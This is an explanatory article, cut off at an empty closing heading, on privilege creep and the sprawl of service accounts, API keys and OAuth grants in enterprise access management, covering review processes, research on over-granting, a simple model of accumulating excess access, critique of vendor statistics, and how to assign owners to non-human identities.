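# Privilege creep and non-human identity sprawl in enterprise access management

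## Accounts, permissions and who governs them

Access management controls which people and programs may use an organisation's systems, and what they may do there. Two chronic problems are privilege creep and non-human identity sprawl. Privilege creep is the build-up of permissions that an account no longer needs. For example, an employee moves to a new role and keeps the old role's access, or a program keeps the broad rights that someone gave it during testing. Non-human identity sprawl occurs when the accounts and keys that software uses multiply until the organisation can no longer list them, identify who is responsible for each, and check what each can do.

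Vendors use different terms for access. Permission, entitlement, privilege and authorisation, for instance, mostly mean the same thing. Flanagan (2025) lists competing definitions side by side in *Terminology in the IDPro Body of Knowledge*, a glossary for identity management professionals, and warns that the list is in no way definitive.

### A clerk and a nightly program

A clerk in accounts payable enters suppliers' invoices into the accounting system and marks them for payment. The system recognises her by an identity, a record that stands for a person, program or device. Her identity is a user account with her name, department and job title attached. When she signs in, she presents a credential, the secret or token that proves her identity, such as a password and a code from her phone. The system then makes two checks, which Microsoft, whose directory software holds the user accounts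 of many large firms, calls authentication and authorisation. Authentication verifies that she is who she says she is, and authorisation verifies that her account has permission to do what she is asking to do.

A permission is the right to do a given thing to a given resource, so reading an invoice and changing one are separate permissions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, and gave reading versus writing as their example. In most firms, administrators group permissions into a role, here "accounts payable clerk", and assign the role as a unit. Her account may hold two or three roles, plus some individual permissions that somebody added on request.

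At night a program collects the invoices that suppliers have emailed to her, matches them against her entries in the accounting system and sends the approved ones to a payment provider. It needs access to all three systems, which it gets through non-human identities, meaning identities that software uses.

An administrator has given an overnight program a service account, meaning an account used by a program instead of a person, on the accounting system. The password is stored in a configuration file because nobody is available to type it when the program runs.

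The payment provider controls access with an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and the key is a long random string that the calling program attaches to every request. The provider checks the key and looks up what its holder may do.

Her mail belongs to her account, and she should not have to give her password to a program, so here the firm uses a standard called OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes OAuth as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering authorisation tokens. The program sends her to the mail service's own sign-in page, where she signs in and agrees that the program may read her mail. The mail service then issues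 the program an access token, which the program presents each time it fetches messages. Her consent, recorded at the mail service, is the OAuth grant. It gives the program delegated access, which means the program acts on her behalf with some of her permissions. Tokens usually expire quickly and the program renews them, but the grant often stays in force until someone withdraws it.

Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which Flanagan's glossary defines as tokens that any party in possession of them can use as well as any other. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a close relative called a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. This arrangement is convenient for software, but it also means that a copied token works as well as the original.

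Software accounts lack some of the protections that human accounts have. According to Microsoft's *Securing workload identities*, workload identities (Microsoft's term for identities that give applications access) cannot perform multifactor authentication, such as confirming a sign-in with a phone, and have to store their secrets somewhere. If a program's secret is in a configuration file, anyone who can read the file can sign in as that program.

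Someone also has to answer for what an account does. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives authorisations a principal, and described it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". This works well for the clerk, because a log entry under her username can be traced to her, but an entry under the nightly program's service account can be traced only to that account. The service account therefore needs an owner, a named person or team answerable for it and its permissions. If the developer who set it up has left and nobody has taken it over, it is an orphaned account, which still works although no one can say whether it should.

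### Least privilege, and the trouble with access nobody uses

The field judges all these accounts by the principle of least privilege, which comes from the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle covered programs from the beginning, although companies later built most of their routines for enforcing it around employees.

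Let H be the set of permissions an identity holds and N the set its current work requires. Least privilege means that H equals N. Excess access is the set of permissions in H but not in N, and privilege creep is the growth of that set over time. Excess access can grow even when no one grants new permissions. For example, when a clerk stops handling expense claims, N shrinks but H stays the same.

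Missing permissions usually get corrected faster than surplus ones. If a permission belongs to N and is missing from H, the clerk cannot do her work and rings the help desk within the hour, but nobody rings about a surplus. Shortages can still be expensive. For *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited retail and investment banks, and members of the team spent three weeks inside one investment bank's security group. They described banks as having to balance two risks, since a security failure can lose a great deal of money, and so can controls so strict that staff cannot finish their jobs on time.

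An unused permission can still do harm. Suppose a clerk covered for a colleague in payroll two years ago, and her account can still open and edit the payroll records. She has not looked at them since and may have forgotten that she can. A thief who tricks her out of her password and login code can open them too, because the authorisation check compares the request with her account's permissions, not with her past use. She could also do damage by mistake, since a bulk correction she runs may change salaries along with invoices if her account can reach both. And she may herself turn dishonest. Sinclair and colleagues describe a clerk who keeps the right to write cheques after a promotion that also lets him edit the cheque records, which the banks call a toxic combination.

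The nightly program can also have more access than it needs. It only has to read invoices and mark them as sent, but whoever installed it may have given its service account full administrative rights because that was the quickest way to make it run. A fault in the program could then wipe the ledger.

An account's permissions limit the damage that anyone can do through it, and unused permissions raise that limit without helping anyone work. A firm deciding how much effort to put into removing them also needs evidence of how often a thief or a mistake does that much damage, which this argument does not provide. Still, Sinclair and colleagues found the argument persuasive enough to call access to systems that employees never use, or do not know about, a risk in its own right, since it can lead to unintended edits, accidental disclosure and insider misuse.

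### Joiners, movers and leavers

The clerk's manager requests access for her account, someone responsible for the accounting system approves it, and an administrator makes the change. This is clear enough in a firm where everyone has one manager. But Sinclair and colleagues encountered banks organised as a matrix, where an employee may report to several managers at once for different projects, and it was often not obvious who should approve a request.

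Access decisions usually start with the personnel department, at least in a large firm. Many organisations classify employment events as joining, moving or leaving, and attach a change of access to each. Microsoft describes a setup process in which a firm first decides which of its systems is authoritative for which facts. The personnel system is normally the authority on who works there and in which department. The firm then connects that system to the central directory of accounts and corrects mismatches, such as a live account for someone who left long ago. It does the same with the separate directories that individual applications keep. From then on, changes in the personnel record are passed on to all these directories.

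When the personnel department enters a clerk as a new employee, software sold by Microsoft creates her user account from that entry. A joiner process then gives her the role that goes with her job. If she later transfers, a mover process should remove the access that only her old job required and add what the new one needs. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who moves from Sales to Marketing, losing the Sales rights and gaining the Marketing ones. When she resigns, a leaver process removes her access, though the firm may keep the identity itself for audits or investigations. Administrators can schedule these tasks to run before, during or after the event, so an account can close on the last working day without anyone having to remember to close it.

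Access management is weakest when an employee changes jobs within the organization. The personnel record shows the new title and manager but not which permissions the employee no longer needs, so someone has to have worked that out beforehand, usually by defining roles carefully.

No such process covers the nightly program, because everything described above begins with an event in a personnel file, and the program has none. A developer created its service account, which will last until somebody deletes it. When the developer resigns, the leaver process closes the developer's own account but leaves the service account running, with its password still valid. The API key at the payment provider also stays active, and the firm's directory may not even list it.

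According to Microsoft's instructions, a firm that gives accounts to visitors but has no database of them must find another way to learn when an account is no longer needed. Non-human identities present the same problem on a larger scale, and Microsoft says they often have no formal lifecycle process. Connecting the personnel system will not create one, so the firm has to build it separately, with its own register and triggers.

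### How access became a matter for auditors

Companies could long treat surplus permissions as untidiness, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed that for those listed in the United States. The Act is a federal law meant to reduce corporate fraud by tightening the rules on financial reporting. According to ISACA's *Identity and Access Management* (2011), Section 404 requires management to state in its report that it is responsible for internal controls over financial reporting, and to assess every year whether those controls work.

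The Act does not specify what controls computer systems should have or how often individual permissions must be checked. It is relevant to the clerk's account because of the ledger. A profit figure is only as trustworthy as the records behind it, which depend on limits on who can alter them. A manager who vouches for the figure therefore needs evidence that only people whose jobs require it can change those records.

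Companies took the details from existing frameworks, above all COBIT, a catalogue of control objectives for corporate IT. ISACA, the association of IT auditors and security professionals that publishes COBIT, reports that companies use it widely for Sarbanes-Oxley work, though it may overstate this because COBIT is its own product. Still, companies clearly had to start documenting and testing that only users who needed an application for their jobs could access it. By 2007, according to Sinclair and colleagues, Sarbanes-Oxley auditors were flagging unnecessary access as a weakness whether or not anyone had misused it.

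This led to the access review, also called certification or recertification, a periodic check in which someone, typically a manager, confirms or revokes each permission. A small office can do this with a spreadsheet. Sinclair and colleagues describe investment banks with thousands of information systems and millions of different entitlements. At that scale no one can compile the lists by hand, so software vendors built products that collect permissions from many systems, present them to reviewers and keep the answers as evidence for the auditor. These products are sold as identity governance and administration (IGA).

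One of the banks in the field study had built tools for auditing access rights in its key applications years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for its own reasons, so the law did not invent the practice. The Act requires a yearly assessment of the controls over financial reporting as a whole, and it was companies and their auditors who counted checks on access among those controls. Listed companies then needed evidence of such checks, which gave software vendors a market.

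Products in that market keep the personnel process's focus on people. Microsoft says its governance product helps a firm answer questions such as which users should have access to which resources and what those users are doing with that access. These are good questions to ask about the clerk, but before a firm can ask them about the nightly program, it must know that the program's accounts exist and find a person who is accountable for them.

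### AI agents, and a firm for the arithmetic

AI agents now hold accounts too. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a mail program. Booth and colleagues describe agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals.

Whether a governance procedure is workable often depends on how many accounts and permissions it has to cover, so all such calculations here use one invented firm. It has 1,000 employees with 100 permissions each. Counting one permission held by one employee as one grant, that makes 100,000 grants. Its software uses 17,000 non-human identities, and it runs 300 AI agents. The figures are round to keep the sums easy to follow, and the firm is far smaller than the banks in the field study. The 100,000 grants don't include the permissions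 of the non-human identities. Even an error-free joiner, mover and leaver process would reach only the 1,000 employees, a little under 6 per cent of the firm's 18,000 human and non-human identities.

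## How people and service accounts accumulate access

*Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), a study of how administrators repair refused requests, notes that users report refusals but rarely notice excessive permissions or complain about them. An administrator who grants too much access therefore rarely hears about it. The excess may prove expensive for the firm, perhaps years later, but only if someone misuses the permission, and the administrator usually faces no consequences.

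Administrators worry about blame. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed thirteen people who managed access to files or rooms at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Most kept proof of who had requested each change, typically the email. This protects administrators if anyone asks why they granted a permission, but it gives them no reason to withdraw the permission later.

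### Transfers and toxic combinations

When the clerk becomes a supervisor, an administrator adds her new permissions at once, because she cannot start without them. Removing the old ones can wait, often for a decent reason, such as a successor who still needs her help at month end. Eventually the successor stops needing help, but nobody tells the administrator. IT staff joked to Sinclair and colleagues that they could trace a person's career through her entitlements, because promotions and transfers rarely removed any.

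Administrators often do not hear that an employee has moved. Six of the thirteen people Bauer and colleagues interviewed described not being told about personnel changes that should have altered someone's access. Large banks change faster than most organisations. At the investment bank in the Dartmouth field study, one business group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organisational structure within a few months, and 158 users in another group changed positions within a few weeks. The structural changes did not necessarily move people to new jobs, but a reorganisation can give an employee a new manager who does not know what her old permissions were for.

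People in the industry gave Sinclair and colleagues examples in which 50 to 90 per cent of those with access to a particular data store also had access, left over from earlier work, to information they no longer needed. These figures are anecdotal, and people tend to pass on the bad examples. The percentages are also of people, so an employee with one forgotten permission counts as much as one with fifty, and the figures do not show that half of all permissions were surplus.

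Leftover access is most dangerous when it combines with new access. The banks use "toxic combination" for any conflict of permissions that lets a user break the law or ethical rules, damage customers' trust, or even appear to act improperly. The accounts-payable clerk in the field study keeps his right to write cheques after his promotion so that he can help at busy times. His new job also lets him delete the cheque records, so he can pay himself and erase the evidence. Each permission has a sensible reason, and a manager checking them one at a time might well approve both.

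To find such conflicts, a firm has to check pairs of permissions. An employee with 100 permissions has 4,950 pairs, and a 101st permission adds 100 more. No manager can judge that many, so the firm needs a list of forbidden pairs prepared in advance. Conflicts can also arise without creep. Sinclair and colleagues describe a trader whose access, by design, covers the holdings of both her own clients and other traders' clients. She could use that information to trade against the other traders' clients.

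Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. By their account, an employee had moved from a compliance job, where he monitored trades, to a trading job, and nobody had removed his old access. He used that access and his knowledge of the controls to trade far beyond the company's limits. He would have kept that knowledge even if the bank had removed his access, so the case cannot show how much of the loss the leftover access caused.

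### Copied access, exceptions and mergers

A new employee needs access on her first day, but in a firm with thousands of systems her manager probably cannot list what the job requires. A common solution, according to Sinclair and colleagues, is to copy the entitlements of the "most well-endowed person in the department". This is a reasonable choice for the manager because that person's access is the most likely to be sufficient, but it is also the most likely to include permissions left over from other jobs. Copying gives those permissions to someone who never did the work they were for, so they remain in the firm after the original employee leaves and his account is closed.

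Sometimes a department gives a new employee their predecessor's account instead of copying its permissions to a new one. One administrator, whom Bauer and colleagues call Ralf, complained that departments did not tell him when people left. When he found out and disabled the account, they objected because a replacement was already using it. The replacement then has all the former employee's access, the logs record her actions under the former employee's name, and the former employee may still know the password.

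Temporary access lasts for a similar reason, since nobody is waiting for it to end once the person who needed it has it. During his interview, Ralf took a call about an employee who was filling in for someone in another department and could not log in to that person's computer. He worked out the problem, decided whether it called for a temporary exception and told his assistant what to do without looking at a screen. This is good service, but an exception agreed by phone has no end date unless somebody writes one down, and Ralf said his own memory was the most complete documentation the organisation had. He disliked exceptions because it was hard to remember they existed. Four of the administrators tried to ban them altogether.

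The evidence on mergers is thinner. Sinclair and colleagues blame mergers for creating firms so large that individual employees go unnoticed, and list acquired divisions among the changes that make entitlements hard to track, but they do not follow anyone's permissions through a merger. Staff of both firms probably need each other's systems quickly, before anyone has matched the two sets of job titles, and administrators likely add the new access on top of the old. If the merger also brings redundancies, the people who knew what an old permission was for may leave.

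### Repairing "access denied"

Administrators also grant excess permissions when they fix access problems. When a user reports that the system has denied her access, the administrator changes a setting and asks her to try again. If she still cannot get in, he tries a broader change, and he stops at the first one that works. This test shows only that H, the permissions she holds, now includes the one she was missing from N, the permissions she needs. The test would also succeed if he had given her access to the whole system, because it does not detect permissions she doesn't need.

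Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, traced many over-grants to this kind of trial and error, and argued that software gives administrators too little information about why it refused a request. Their study covered 486 real cases, according to Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Paranoia to Compliance*. Administrators resolved 38.1 per cent of the access-denied issues by granting too much, according to Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*. The share among routine help-desk requests may well be lower, because the cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people ask for help when they are stuck. Busch and colleagues read 316 forum posts from 2017 to 2023 about securing systems and found that access control was still among the hardest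 subjects for the people asking.

Two experiments suggest how much of this comes from poor information. In the *Multiview* trial, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students repaired five faults based on real cases, sometimes with a diagnostic report from the researchers' tool and sometimes without. They could also use search engines. A security expert judged 44 per cent of the repairs made without the report to be insecure, compared with 2 per cent of those made with it. In one task, a student volunteer needed to see the current year's university applications. Seven of the ten participants who had no report made a security mistake. Four participants added the volunteer to the admission officers' group, whose members could also open financial records.

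In the other experiment, 32 administrators worked on six real faults. They introduced 27 over-grants when using the software's original log messages, and one when using messages the researchers had improved. Shen and colleagues had also examined five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, 14.1 to 64.7 per cent of the places where the code could refuse access logged nothing at the default setting.

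Both trials were small, and in each the researchers were testing their own tool. Still, many participants granted too much access even though no users were pressing them to fix the problem. So administrators who cannot see why access was denied will often over-grant even without much pressure. Incentives matter more after the fix, because nobody has a reason to revisit permissions that work.

### Tight controls and shared passwords

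If a firm responds by making access harder to get, staff may work around the controls. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied what 118 people in a multinational company said about its access controls and their own behaviour. The problems came mostly from the procedures for changing permissions, which could be slow, and from inexperienced decision-makers. In response, staff got around the controls, for example by sharing passwords. These are self-reports from one company, so they cannot show how common the practice is elsewhere.

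Password sharing gives people excess access that does not appear in any list of permissions. If a clerk lends a colleague her password so that he can read one invoice, he gains every permission she has, but the firm's records do not change. If an organisation cuts permissions sharply and staff respond by sharing passwords, its recorded excess could therefore fall while people's actual access grows. Slow procedures may also encourage managers to request more access than they need, since it is sensible to ask for everything at the start if a change takes three weeks.

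### Service accounts

The bank study and the interviews mostly concern people. The argument that service accounts accumulate access is based more on how software works, with some evidence from web servers.

Developers create service accounts when programs need them, outside the personnel process, and usually choose the permissions themselves. They may not know every resource a program will use, particularly if some of its work happens only at year end. An employee who is denied access can call someone, but a nightly payment program that is denied access stops, and suppliers are not paid on time. Full administrative rights remove that risk, but a service account has no user who might notice what else it can access.

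The account can later need less access without anyone noticing. Suppose a new version of the program no longer reads the supplier file. The program works, so the developer has no reason to change the account's permissions.

Repairing a web server's permissions can give other users access they don't need. A web server runs under its own account, and it cannot deliver a page if that account lacks permission to pass through one of the directories above the file. The narrow repair gives only that account permission on only that directory. In the *Multiview* trial, five of the ten participants without a report made an insecure repair to a fault of this kind. Three of the five had copied forum commands that let every user of the machine pass through all the directories involved.

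Sharing a service account makes excess permissions harder to see. If three programs each need ten different permissions, with no overlap, and a developer runs them all under one account to avoid two extra requests, that account needs 30 permissions. The account appears to have no excess because every permission is in use, but each program has 20 permissions it doesn't need, and an attacker who takes over any one program gets all 30.

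Something similar happens when an application serves many people through one database account. Shen and colleagues explain that when a database refuses access, the account involved is usually the application's, not the end user's. An administrator who expands that account's access to help one user expands it for the whole application, and then only the application's own checks limit what the other users can do. The refusal message may not show the administrator which privilege to grant. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, has twelve levels of privilege, but its standard refusal message names the table without naming the account or the missing privilege.

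Removing access from a service account is riskier than removing it from a person, because few people know what depends on it. Employees also sometimes lose access they need in a review, and Sinclair and colleagues found that one cause was hidden dependencies, where work in one application required access to another. An employee can report the problem, but a program that runs once a quarter may not fail until months later, and whoever investigates may not realize that the change caused the failure. Administrators will get complaints if removing a permission stops the payroll, but probably won't if they leave it in place, so they leave it. Over time, fewer people remember what the permission was for.

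### Why roles did not stop the drift

Role-based access control, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has promoted since the mid-1990s, was supposed to make this manageable. If all of an employee's permissions come from her role, she loses the old permissions when a transfer gives her a new role in place of the old one.

This depends on having far fewer roles than people, which is hard to achieve in a large firm. Sinclair and colleagues report that a team at one very large retail bank spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications, and that the bank expected reviewing those roles to take significant ongoing work. A team at another firm estimated that its existing applications would produce far more simple roles than the firm had employees.

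The usual name for this is role explosion. Suppose the invented firm of 1,000 employees has 20 departments, 5 levels of seniority and 4 offices, and that each of these affects what a person needs. That gives 400 possible roles (20 × 5 × 4), or an average of 2.5 employees per role, before any exceptions. The firm can merge roles, but then each merged role includes permissions that some of its holders don't need. If one of the 30 people in a role needs an extra permission and an administrator adds it to the role, the other 29 get it without needing it. Narrow roles avoid this but bring back the long lists that roles were meant to replace.

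The investment bank planned to use software that finds roles by grouping people with similar permissions. Sinclair and colleagues doubted that these groups would match real jobs. Grouping people by their current permissions can also make outdated access official. If half a department still has access from a project that ended last year, the software may build that access into a role, and every new member then receives it.

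Someone still has to remove an employee's old role after a transfer, and if nobody does, she collects roles just as she once collected permissions. In the traditional research model, a user often has several roles but takes on only one at a time, which limits the harm. At the investment bank, however, all of a user's roles were always active. The team there concluded that managing roles would depend less on technology than on business processes. Six years later, Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, drew on studies with 52 participants from four companies and called current practice "dysfunctional at best".

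### How much excess builds up

A simple model shows how these additions build up against a yearly review. Let u be the number of a person's permissions that fall out of need each year, and p the share of her excess that each review removes. If E(n) is her excess just before the nth review, then (1 − p)E(n) remains after it, and another u permissions join it during the following year:

E(n + 1) = (1 − p)E(n) + u

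The excess stops growing when each review removes as much as a year adds, so that pE = u and E = u/p. If u = 2, the excess tends towards 40 permissions per person when reviewers remove 5 per cent of it each year, and towards 4 when they remove half. In the invented firm, that would mean 40,000 or 4,000 surplus grants out of 100,000.

For someone who starts with no excess, E(n) = (u/p)(1 − (1 − p)^n), which gives these values:

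| Excess just before the review in year | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 4.0 |
| Long run | 40 | 4 |

With weak reviews, the excess takes about 14 years to reach half its limit and 45 years to reach 90 per cent of it, longer than most people stay with one employer. A firm could run poor reviews for a decade and see the excess rise slowly every year without learning where it would level off. The excess builds up sooner when a new employee is given a copy of a colleague's permissions. If she inherits 16 surplus permissions from someone who has been there ten years, she will have about 26 after her own first ten years, as if she had been there for twenty.

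The values of u and p are illustrative. For simplicity, the model assumes that both stay constant, that everyone is alike, and that reviewers never remove access a person needs. Surplus access from copying or a careless repair must also be counted in u or included in the starting amount.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that reviewers are equally likely to remove any surplus permission. Suppose one in ten has a description so obscure that no reviewer dares to remove it. If reviewers remove half of the others at each review, those level off at 3.6 per person. The obscure ones keep accumulating at 0.2 per person per year, and after 18 years they also reach 3.6.

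For a service account that nobody reviews, p is zero, so its excess access has no limit. The excess is whatever the developer gave it at the start, plus u for every year the account has existed.

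## Counting non-human identities and giving each an owner

Few firms have a complete list of their service accounts, and a firm cannot review an account that is missing from its list. According to KPMG's *Cybersecurity considerations report 2026* (2026), many organisations have no clear inventory of their non-human agents and cannot easily tell human, machine and AI agent identities apart. KPMG advises them to build a central identity store and keep it continuously up to date.

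### Building the list

Counting non-human identities starts with exports from every system that creates accounts or stores their credentials. The central directory holds service accounts for the firm's own servers, and each cloud platform has its own roles and service identities. Business applications need separate exports because many let an administrator create a local account without using the directory. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* describes data from customers of Veza, which sells permission-tracking software. In that data, ungoverned permissions rose from 5 to 28 per cent of the total in a year, and local accounts were a major cause.

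Code repositories, where developers keep their programs, often contain keys that someone pasted in. Other keys and passwords are in secret stores, protected databases from which programs fetch them. Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025) puts the number of these stores at five or more per organisation. Certificate authorities keep records of the certificates they have issued, the digital documents that let a machine prove its identity.

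Different systems hold the nightly payment program's service account, OAuth grant and API key, so no single export would list all three. The payment provider issued the key, so the firm may find it only as a string in a configuration file. Even a thorough search of the code can miss keys. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025) reports that 43 per cent of the exposed secrets Entro found were outside code repositories, in places such as build logs and chat messages. Cabra is Entro's director of product marketing, and Entro sells tools that search those places.

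The exports overlap, so the next step is to merge duplicates. The same password may appear in a secret store, a configuration file and an old chat message. Staff should merge records only if they describe the same account on the same system. The safest way to match them is by the system's internal identifier or, for a key, a fingerprint computed from the key, because names change and two systems can use the same name. The nightly program still needs separate entries for its service account, API key and OAuth grant, since someone will eventually have to close each one separately. A common label can link all three to the program.

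Each entry should record the identity's purpose, owner, permissions, credential age, last use and dependent systems. Software can usually supply the permissions and dates, but a person has to write the purpose, and it should be specific. "Payment integration" could justify almost any permission. If the entry says "sends approved supplier invoices to the payment provider every night", a reviewer can see that the account doesn't need access to payroll. Dependent systems are the hardest to identify, because sign-in logs show which machines use an account but not which other programs need the results.

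The last step is to compare the list with those logs. An account that signs in but is not on the list may be a single omission, or the firm may never have exported accounts from a whole application. The logs are incomplete too, since ninety days of records will not show a program that runs only at year end, and some applications record no sign-ins.

The firm has to repeat the whole procedure, because a list made in March will not include accounts created in April. Gaps are common even among firms that have tools for this. In the *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), a survey by Delinea, another seller, 90 per cent of respondents reported some gap in their view of their identities.

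### Why the published ratios disagree

The invented firm has 17 non-human identities per employee, which is at the bottom of the published range of 17 to 144 per person.

The lowest ratio of machine identities to people comes from Veza (2025), which analysed its customers' systems and counted workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools and certificates as machine identities. It is less clear whom Veza counted as people. According to Help Net Security, 3.8 million dormant accounts made up 38 per cent of the users in the customers' identity providers, the services that handle sign-in, which implies about 10 million users. The same data included 2,188 powerful machine identities, about 0.01 per cent of the total, which implies about 22 million machine identities. These totals give a ratio of roughly 2 to 1, or at most a little over 4 to 1 allowing for rounding. Veza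 says it normalised its findings across customers, so it may have averaged their ratios. It may also have counted people instead of their accounts. Either would be reasonable, but the same data can evidently produce very different ratios.

The figure of about 80 machine identities per human comes from a survey of 2,600 cybersecurity decision makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) reports the ratio as 82 to 1. Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* (2026), an article sceptical of all these numbers, attributes 80 to 1 to KPMG. KPMG's source, cited in a footnote, is CyberArk's press release, so both figures come from the same survey.

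The figure of 109 to 1 comes from the next edition of that survey, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), which had 2,930 respondents. It includes 79 AI agents per human, leaving 30 for everything else, such as service accounts, secrets, certificates and tokens. CyberArk's announcement the year before did not give a separate number for agents. If agents were a small part of the 82, the other identities fell by more than half in a year when CyberArk's respondents expected them to double. More likely, respondents changed what they included or were guessing both times. About 86 per cent of the 2026 respondents were executives or senior managers, who probably had not counted the identities themselves.

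Entro's ratio of 144 to 1 again comes from customers' systems, where its researchers analysed more than 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025. The ratio was 92 to 1 a year earlier, according to Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025), so it rose by about 56 per cent. Cabra says the number of non-human identities rose by 44 per cent. If both figures are right, the number of humans fell by about 8 per cent. Entro's set of customers may also have changed, in which case some of the apparent growth is only a difference between customers.

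The estimate of 25 to 50 non-human identities per human identity has the least evidence. Security Point Break says this range was commonly used at EIC, an identity industry conference, in 2026, but doesn't explain how it was calculated. A member of Gartner's *Identity & Access Management (IAM)* forum gave the same range without citing a source.

An average of these figures would be meaningless because they count different things. The nightly program could count as one identity if the firm counts programs, or three if it counts the service account, API key and OAuth grant. Including the account's password, the current access token and the server's certificate would bring the total to six. Certificates are a particular problem. Palo Alto Networks notes that the maximum lifetime of public web certificates is being cut in stages from 398 days to 47, so a firm that counted every certificate issued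 in a year could see that number rise about eightfold without adding any programs.

Repetition also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure* describes a survey of 515 identity and security leaders by the software company ManageEngine. Nearly half reported ratios above 100 to 1, and some sectors reached 500 to 1. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* (2026) credits very similar figures to another company, Obsidian Security. Such ratios also appear in academic work. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses both 80 to 1 and 144 to 1.

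Most of these ratios come from companies that sell identity products, and a high number helps them sell. The ratios could still be accurate, and Veza, which published the lowest, also sells identity products. Non-human identities probably outnumber people at most large organisations. A firm planning the work should use its own count and state what it counts as one identity.

### The claim that 97 per cent have too much access

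Entro Security (2024) announced that 97 per cent of non-human identities have excessive privileges, and the trade press repeated the figure. The report Entro was announcing gives a figure of 90 per cent and applies it to tokens. One identity can have several tokens, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

In that report, Entro Security does not define "excessive" or say how long a permission had to go unused before it counted. The research combined customers' data with surveys and other companies' reports, and readers cannot tell which produced the 90 per cent figure. Entro acknowledges that its customers may not be typical.

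The definition could account for nearly all of the result. Suppose a single surplus permission is enough to make an identity "excessive". If every identity has 100 permissions, and each permission independently has a chance q of being surplus, the share of identities with at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^100

This reaches 97 per cent when q is only about 3.4 per cent. The headline would therefore be true both of a firm whose programs need 96 or 97 of every 100 permissions they hold and of a firm in far more danger, where almost every program has full administrative rights.

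A year later, Entro published a much lower figure. Cabra reports that nearly 9 per cent of non-human identities on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, were overprivileged, which he explains as having more access than they use. Read literally, that includes an identity with one unused permission, so Entro presumably allowed some tolerance. The figure also covers only one platform. It seems unlikely that companies fixed most of the problem in a year, and a change of definition explains the drop more easily.

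Palo Alto Networks found excessive permissions in 99 per cent of more than 680,000 cloud identities, including those of human users, according to ITPro's *Vast majority of breaches enabled by preventable gaps, identity weaknesses*. The 99 and 9 per cent figures for cloud identities are hard to reconcile unless the two companies used very different thresholds. Neither the 97 nor the 99 per cent figure shows how much access a firm could safely remove.

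### Choosing an owner

An owner has to know what the account is for, be able to change the program that uses it, and still be there in a few years. The obvious candidates are the person who created the account, the team that runs the application and the manager who pays for it.

An account's creator knows the most about it at first, and the system's records often show who the creator was. But creators can leave the organisation while their accounts remain. Cabra reports that 7.5 per cent of machine identities in cloud environments are between five and ten years old, while the median employee stays 3.9 years. Some accounts have no human creator because, as KPMG points out, other non-human identities may have created them.

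The application team is more durable. Its members can read the code, test a smaller set of permissions and repair the program if the test breaks it. But each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with the account, and a reorganisation can dissolve the team. The budget holder has the authority to shut an application down, and the firm will notice if that post is vacant. However, a finance director who pays for the payment program is unlikely to know which database permissions it needs, and may approve them all.

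The application team is probably the best owner for most accounts, with one named member responsible for each account and a deputy. The creator should record the account's purpose when setting it up. The budget holder can settle disputes and should appoint a new owner if the team no longer exists. This division is based on what each of them knows and can do. The industry surveys do not compare how well different ownership rules work.

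The team that runs the nightly program should own its OAuth grant, because the clerk who consented to the grant cannot judge how the program works. If several teams share a service account, one of them can own it temporarily, but the lasting fix is to give each program its own account.

An organization can keep the owner field accurate by refusing to create any account or key without a named owner and by extending its leaver process. Before closing a developer's user account, it should list every non-human identity she owns and have her manager name a new owner for each. The same should happen when she changes teams.

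### When nobody claims an account

Some accounts will still have no owner after the firm has asked every team. The security team should take temporary ownership of these, so that someone is responsible for finding out what they do. Creation logs, code history and the machines an account signs in from may identify the right team. In the meantime, the firm can work through four steps, leaving the irreversible one until last:

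1. **Restrict.** Block new permissions, and limit sign-ins to the machines that already use the account. If it has administrative rights and the logs show no use of them, remove those first.
2. **Watch.** Record what the account does for long enough to include month end, quarter end and, where the account might touch the annual accounts, year end.
3. **Disable.** Switch the account off but keep its settings, so that staff can restore it within minutes. This is best done on a quiet weekday morning, with the help desk warned in advance.
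4. **Delete.** Remove the account and its credentials after a further waiting period. A new account with the same name may not recover the old one's permissions, because many systems attach them to an internal identifier.

The order is a compromise, because someone could steal and use the account's password for as long as the firm is watching. An account that can change payment details may therefore deserve only a few days of watching, while the firm can watch one that only reads low-risk information until year end. Some outside providers let a customer revoke a key but not pause it, so the firm should have a replacement ready before revoking such a key.

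### How much work ownership creates

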